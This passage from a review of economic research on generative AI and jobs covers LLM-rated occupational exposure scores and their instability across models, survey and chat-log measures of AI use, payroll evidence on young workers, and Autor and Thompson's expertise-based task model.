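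Time weights still give every worker in an occupation the same score, an old objection to Frey and Osborne. Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?*, avoided this by using a British survey in which workers rate how important 44 activities are in their own jobs. They also lowered the threshold from a 50% time saving to 25%, and let LLM raters spread probabilities across the classes instead of choosing one. About 94% of jobs had some exposure, but only 13% scored above 0.5.

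### Scores that outlived their models

Researchers and policy analysts were still using the 2023 scores in 2026. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research arm of the AI company Cohere, traced how the scores had spread, often without the warnings attached to them. By June 2026, the best models scored 26% higher than GPT-4 on an index of AI capabilities compiled by Epoch AI. The ratings therefore described less capable models than the best available in 2026, though the 26% difference doesn't mean that 26% more tasks were exposed.

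Researchers outside the United States also used the scores. Those in Denmark and the United Kingdom had to match American occupations to their own countries' classifications, and the Danish team could study only occupations with a clean match. O*NET has no separate category for data workers, who label and prepare the material AI companies use for training. Lund and colleagues also return to the concern about treating tasks as separate, citing a model by Mert Demirer and coauthors in which AI takes over chains of neighbouring steps, so whether a task is automated depends partly on the tasks before and after it.

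In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) reran the same rubric with three newer models and found that average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6 between raters, with agreement as low as 57%. According to *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk*, an IZA World of Labor opinion piece by one of the three researchers, the share of occupations with high direct exposure ranged from 14% to 51% across GPT-4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5.

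Part of that range could reflect real progress, since newer models can do more. But the rater changed along with the technology, so the exercise can't separate the two effects. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* calls the approach "circular" and recommends that studies using such scores report results from several models.

Models do not always disagree widely, however. Three models applied the rubric in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* to almost 18,000 tasks, and their average scores for occupations were 29.0, 29.3 and 33.1. The rubric screens out physical tasks first, which may leave less room for interpretation. The models could still share mistakes.

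### Scoring from evidence

Another response is to have the rater consult outside evidence. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, gave LLMs news reports and research abstracts about what AI could do, along with O*NET's descriptions of working conditions. Changing only the setting that controls randomness in a model's answers altered the label for more than 20% of tasks without this material, but for less than 1.6% with it.

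Human and LLM judges also preferred the evidence-based label in over 72% of the cases where the two methods disagreed. That result deserves less weight than the first. In a later paper, the team did not count such pairwise comparisons from its development work as evidence, because it had chosen the test cases rather than sampling them at random.

*Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) replaces the rater's opinion with simulated interactions between a user and an LLM. By this measure, 46.6% of occupations had at least half their tasks at medium or high exposure, meaning a time saving of 25% or more, compared with 68.7% under the rubric. This suggests that an LLM tends to predict larger savings from a task description than it achieves in simulated work.

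The newest re-estimate is in *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026). Seven freely downloadable models rated 18,796 tasks under a rubric updated for AI agents that can browse the web and use office software. The models had to split each task into steps and base its label on the steps that take up most of the time. One version of the index averages the seven ratings, and another adjusts the mix of models to fit records of what people use Anthropic's Claude for.

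Compared with GPT-4's ratings in 2023, most of the seven models put more tasks in E1. But they put far fewer in the classes that need extra software or image recognition: 12% to 24% of tasks, down from 41%. Whether exposure has gone up or down since 2023 therefore depends on how much those classes count. The table shows how many millions of US workers are in occupations with a score above 0.5:

| Weight on tasks that need extra software or vision | 2023 scores | New index, plain average | New index, adjusted to Claude use |
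|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (as in alpha) | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| 0.5 (as in beta) | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| 1 (as in zeta) | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

Mouchel and colleagues argue that the right weight depends on what the index is for, so no data can determine it. Someone asking which jobs a chatbot could change now should use the first row, where the new count is higher than the old one. Someone planning for the next decade might prefer the last row, where it is much lower.

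The evidence supplied to the models matters about as much. Without the background material and the instruction to split up tasks, the plain average at a weight of 0.5 puts 69.0 million workers above the line instead of 39.0 million. The team added both at the same time, so it can't tell which one lowered the count, and together they did not make the index better at ranking tasks by observed use. The seven models are also much smaller than the leading systems they were rating, which may have made their ratings cautious. The index weights tasks by frequency alone, so a five-minute call counts as much as a four-hour report done equally often.

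Some occupations' scores changed a lot when adjusted to Claude use. Court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21 and general paediatricians from 0.48 to 0.05, because much of their work happens in person or in real time. Paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86, and market research analysts from 0.50 to 0.89.

Exposure also became more concentrated among the well paid. In 2023 the best-paid fifth of workers had 2.8 times the average exposure of the worst-paid fifth. The ratio is 3.9 in the plain average and 4.9 in the adjusted version. Part of this increase may come from the sources, because business and technology news covers office work better than construction, and Claude's users are mostly knowledge workers.

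## 2025 and 2026: testing exposure against use, jobs and expertise

By 2025, enough people were using AI at work for researchers to compare exposure scores with actual use, and enough time had passed since ChatGPT's release to look for effects on employment. Autor separately asked whether even a perfect measure of exposure can show who gains and who loses.

### What workers use AI for

Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, surveyed nearly 14,000 American workers in four waves between August 2025 and May 2026. They identified each worker's occupation, then listed its ten most important activities according to O*NET. Workers ticked the activities they did, and then the ones for which they regularly used generative AI. The adoption rate for each task is the share of workers doing it who regularly use generative AI for it.

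Bick and colleagues compared AI adoption with AIOE, Webb's patent score, the suitability index and the scores from "GPTs are GPTs". Depending on the score, exposure explained between 5% and 53% of the variation in adoption across occupations, and between 7% and 44% across tasks. Clerical workers used AI less than expected from their scores, perhaps because of privacy rules or modest technical skills. Jobs with low scores but high adoption tended to give workers a lot of autonomy.

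Use was also uneven among people doing the same work. Four in five occupations had adoption rates above 20%, but only one in six exceeded 70%, and no task did. Experience seems to partly explain this, since people who used AI for one task were more likely to use it for others.

Low adoption doesn't prove that a score is wrong, because a clerk whose employer bans chatbots may still have work that a chatbot could do. The survey also covers only people who have jobs, so it can't detect work that AI has taken over completely.

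Chat logs are the other main source on use. AI companies sort conversations by O*NET task, which gives them far more data than any survey and shows whether users hand over a task or ask for help with it. But the sorting software usually has no information about the user's occupation. Bick and colleagues point out that it put more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations under "Edit written materials or documents", although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists that task. A lawyer's request to edit a contract, for example, may be sorted there when it belongs under drafting legal documents. The correlations between the survey and the logs from Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, and among the three sets of logs, were all below 0.4.

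The people who use a chatbot are also an unusual sample of the workforce. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, report that computer and mathematical occupations account for 3.4% of US employment but 32% of consumer conversations with Claude and 52% of conversations through its business channel. To test how much this matters, they took an exposure score that combines the 2023 task ratings with chat shares and changed only the source of the chats. With the earliest consumer data from Claude, one standard deviation more exposure lowered employment by 0.12 percentage points. With the latest consumer data, it lowered employment by 0.22 points, and with business data the estimated effect on employment was positive.

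Yin and Ogut then reweighted the chats to match the mix of occupations in the workforce. The estimated effect shrank by 93% with Claude data, making it indistinguishable from zero, and by 42% with Copilot data. This correction may go too far, because it treats the whole gap between an occupation's share of chats and its share of jobs as specific to the platform. Programmers may also chat more because AI is especially useful for programming, and an exposure score should reflect that usefulness.

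### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence on employment comes from the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 16% relative to the least exposed. The estimate controls for anything that affected a whole firm in a given month. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady.

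In the August 2026 version, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use a simpler measure. They rank occupations by GPT-4's beta scores from 2023 and divide them into five groups. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). On the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025, so the gap grew by more than the change from 16% to 19% between versions suggests.

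Most of the adjustment came from firms hiring fewer young people, and base pay hardly moved. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mainly use Claude to automate tasks, although this result depends on chat logs. Young workers lost ground in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, the kind found in textbooks, while experienced workers gained in those that rely on tacit knowledge. This pattern again follows Polanyi's distinction, but the vulnerable jobs are now those that rely on written knowledge rather than programmable rules.

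*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) challenges the usual explanation that ChatGPT made exposed jobs less secure. Frank and colleagues used unemployment insurance claims to estimate the risk of unemployment in 22 broad groups of occupations. In the most exposed groups, the risk began rising in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release in November, and then levelled off. The risk also tracked interest rates, which began to rise about eight months before the release. Once Frank and colleagues allowed exposed occupations to respond differently to interest rates, the extra effect of exposure after ChatGPT was no longer significant.

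Unemployment claims miss graduates who never found a job, and they are the people most affected if firms hire less rather than lay off workers, so Frank and colleagues also studied more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates from 2021 onward entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier graduates, and again the gap opened before ChatGPT. But the job records end in December 2024, too early to explain why the gap in the payroll data kept widening in 2025 and 2026.

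Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that the gap remains when they control for interest rates and kept growing long after rates peaked. They acknowledge that it shrinks when they control for education, that some of the trends predate generative AI, and that the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. They present their findings as descriptive, not as an estimate of AI's effect.

The two studies are compatible, since higher interest rates could have weakened exposed jobs in 2022 and AI could have weakened them further later. Neither study can show whether this happened, because both compare occupations by exposure score and don't observe which employers adopted AI. Both therefore have the problem Rai identified, that exposure is hard to distinguish from cognitive work in general.

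### Equal exposure, opposite outcomes

In slides for an MIT course in March 2026, Autor and Thompson (2026) write that economists "habitually equate" exposure with job loss. This describes many users of the scores better than it describes the researchers who built them. Felten and colleagues meant "exposure" to be neutral, and Eloundou and colleagues also decline to distinguish tasks AI would help with from tasks it would take over.

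Autor and Thompson, in *Expertise*, the 2025 paper on which the slides draw, argue that what happens to workers depends on which tasks a machine removes. Their main example is two clerical occupations that both did a lot of routine work in 1980:

| | Real hourly wage, 1980 to 2018 | Employment, 1980 to 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| **Accounting clerks** | $13.07 to $18.17 (+39%) | 1.62 million to 1.11 million (−32%) |
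| **Inventory clerks** | $14.30 to $12.43 (−13%) | 0.54 million to 1.48 million (+175%) |

Software took over much of accounting clerks' basic bookkeeping and left them with problems that required training to solve. It took over the harder part of inventory clerks' work, such as computing prices and keeping records, and left them counting and moving stock. Counting routine tasks would not have shown this difference.

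The argument relies on bundling. In earlier task models, employers can assign each task separately to whichever group of workers does it most cheaply. Autor and Thompson assume instead that everyone in an occupation must do all the tasks that machines don't. They rank tasks by the expertise required, from 0 to 1, and assume that a worker can do any task at or below their own level. Let φ be the hardest task in an occupation, e a worker's expertise, and I the hardest task that machines can do. The worker qualifies for the occupation if

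max(e, I) ≥ φ

If φ is 0.6 and I is 0.3, 40% of workers qualify, because the model spreads workers evenly along the scale. If I rises to 0.5, the same 40% qualify, but machines do more of the easier tasks, so each worker produces and earns more. Once I passes 0.6, machines can do every expert task. Only generic work that anyone can do remains, such as boxing light items, so new workers enter and the wage falls.

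### Measuring expertise by rare words

To test this, Autor and Thompson needed to know how much expertise each task required. They reasoned that specialists develop words for things that outsiders rarely discuss, so a task description full of such words probably describes expert work. A standard index of 140,000 English words gives high scores to words that are common and appear in many subjects. "Color" scores 61.0 and "luminance" 30.5, which means "luminance" is roughly a thousand times rarer. Autor and Thompson subtracted these scores from 100, so that rarer words counted as more expert. They then averaged the results over the words in each task, and averaged the task scores over each occupation.

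The method works without anyone having to judge how difficult a job is, but it makes some odd mistakes. "Mop" is rare in print, so Autor and Thompson adjust the scores using a list of words that nine- and ten-year-olds know. In their slides, "Sing a cappella or with musical accompaniment" still scores 11.25, against 4.15 for monitoring aircraft at an airport. Executives score too low because their task descriptions use vague phrases such as "prepare plans".

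On average, though, the measure predicts pay. An additional standard deviation of expertise was associated with wages 16 log points higher in 1980 and 31 log points higher in 2018. Controlling for education and broad occupational group reduces these figures to 7 and 12. Autor and Thompson's *Beyond Job Displacement*, an essay on the same research, mistakenly presents the larger figures as the results after these controls.

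Autor and Thompson next compared the 1977 DOT with the 2018 edition of O*NET to find which tasks had disappeared and which were new. They used a language model to turn each task description into a list of 1,536 numbers, with similar lists for descriptions that have similar meanings. They counted a 1977 task as removed if it had no close match in 2018, and a 2018 task as added if it had no close match in 1977. For file clerks, operating a keypunch to enter data on cards was removed, and entering data into computer systems was added. These are arguably the same task done with different machines, so the method may sometimes count a change of tools as a change of tasks.

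The change in expertise from removing tasks is the average score of the remaining tasks minus the average score of all the original tasks. For example, an occupation with four tasks that score 2, 1, −1 and −2 has an average of 0. Removing the two easiest tasks raises the average to 1.5, while removing the two hardest lowers it to −1.5. Either way, the occupation loses half its tasks, so a simple count would give it the same exposure.

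### What happened in 303 occupations

Autor and Thompson applied these measures to 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018. A rise of one standard deviation in required expertise predicted wage growth about 18 log points higher. A rise of a tenth of a standard deviation predicted employment growth about 5 log points lower. Gaining tasks was separately associated with growth in both wages and employment. These relationships are statistically significant but leave most of the variation unexplained. The change in expertise alone accounts for under 4% of the differences in wage growth and about 2% of those in employment growth.

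Autor and Thompson then returned to the 2003 model's prediction that pay for routine work would fall. Employment in routine-intensive occupations did shrink, but their wages did not consistently fall. An AI model classified as routine half of all tasks in 1977 and 66% of the tasks that later disappeared. For each occupation, Autor and Thompson calculated how average expertise would change if every routine task vanished. Average expertise would rise by about two standard deviations for accounting clerks and fall by about two for payroll clerks, although the two groups had earned similar wages in 1980.

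These predictions helped explain changes in pay. Relative wages rose in occupations where routine tasks had been the easy part of the job and fell where they had been the expert part, so routine occupations as a group showed no clear trend. The number of exposed tasks still mattered. With expertise held constant, wages grew less in occupations that had more routine tasks to lose.

The size of the effect is harder to interpret. Jobs with a predicted expertise gain one standard deviation higher had about 5 log points more wage growth, but their measured expertise rose by only 0.04 standard deviations more. If the whole wage effect came through measured expertise, a one standard deviation gain in measured expertise would raise wages by well over 100 log points, compared with 18 in the direct estimate. Either the word scores miss much of the change in expertise, or the prediction reflects something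 else about these jobs.

The evidence on employment is weaker. In the full sample, predicted expertise gains had no significant effect on employment. The effect became significant only after Autor and Thompson dropped four occupations whose employment had collapsed: telephone operators, office machine operators, textile machine operators and lathe operators. They attribute the collapse to automation and trade, and note that these cases contradict the model's assumption that every job contains some work that machines can't do. Dropping these occupations helps show the pattern in the others, but it also removes some of the clearest cases of machines eliminating jobs, the outcome many people want an exposure score to predict.

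### Supply or demand?

Autor and Thompson explain the employment results through the supply of workers, arguing that fewer people qualify when a job requires more expertise. Their formal model supports only part of this explanation. In the model, workers can enter an occupation if they can do its hardest task, so automating the easy tasks doesn't shrink the pool of qualified workers. It can only make the occupation grow more slowly than others that more people can now enter. The statistical tests instead use average expertise, which does rise when easy tasks disappear.

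The model also assumes that demand for every occupation is elastic, meaning that when its output gets 1% cheaper, customers buy over 1% more. Without this assumption, what happened to accounting clerks has a simpler explanation. Software let each clerk handle more accounts, and businesses had a limited number of accounts to keep, so they needed fewer clerks. In a footnote, Autor and Thompson call such saturated demand a "plausible alternative interpretation". Wages could still have risen if the clerks who remained were more productive or better qualified.

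Demand is a weaker explanation for what happened to inventory clerks. The growth of online shopping must have created many warehouse jobs, but higher demand alone should have raised pay. That wages fell while hiring grew rapidly suggests that more people could do the work, or that employers were recruiting people with fewer qualifications. Autor and Thompson can't confidently tell how much of the fall came from lower pay for the same workers and how much from a change in who held the job.

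### From computers to generative AI

All this evidence comes from the computer era, so the paper "predicts the past", in the words of the slides. Generative AI could remove a different mix of tasks, including nonroutine ones. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson apply the theory to software engineers. They expect AI to take over routine coding, which is a minor task for senior engineers but the main skill of junior ones. Senior pay should therefore rise and entry-level pay should fall, while employment may grow as people with less technical training enter the field.

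So far, the payroll data show the opposite of what happened to inventory clerks. Employment of young workers in exposed occupations, including software development, has fallen, and base pay has barely changed. This doesn't refute the theory, because employers can stop hiring much faster than they can cut salaries, and new entrants to these occupations might not be recent graduates.

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, used the theory to build a forward-looking score. They had LLMs rate the expertise needed for each O*NET task, with and without an AI assistant, and estimated how many more workers could qualify for each occupation. Occupations with nearly identical exposure differed substantially on this measure. In their simulations, easier entry narrows wage gaps between occupations, but productivity gains widen them by more, so inequality rises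 overall. They warn that the ratings of how AI changes the expertise needed are hard to check.

Other models also suggest that the arrangement of exposed tasks matters. In one by Menaka Hampole and coauthors, workers can shift effort from exposed tasks to the rest of the job, which can offset some or all of the wage loss. In the Demirer model of chained steps, neighbouring exposed tasks are easier to hand to AI than scattered ones.

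Bouke Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey conducted an early test with data from the AI era, using job advertisements from 39 countries. According to Hosseini and Lichtinger's summary of the study, advertised wages rose after ChatGPT's release where automation raised the expertise a job required, but not where automation lowered it. Exposure alone still predicted a fall in the number of advertisements.
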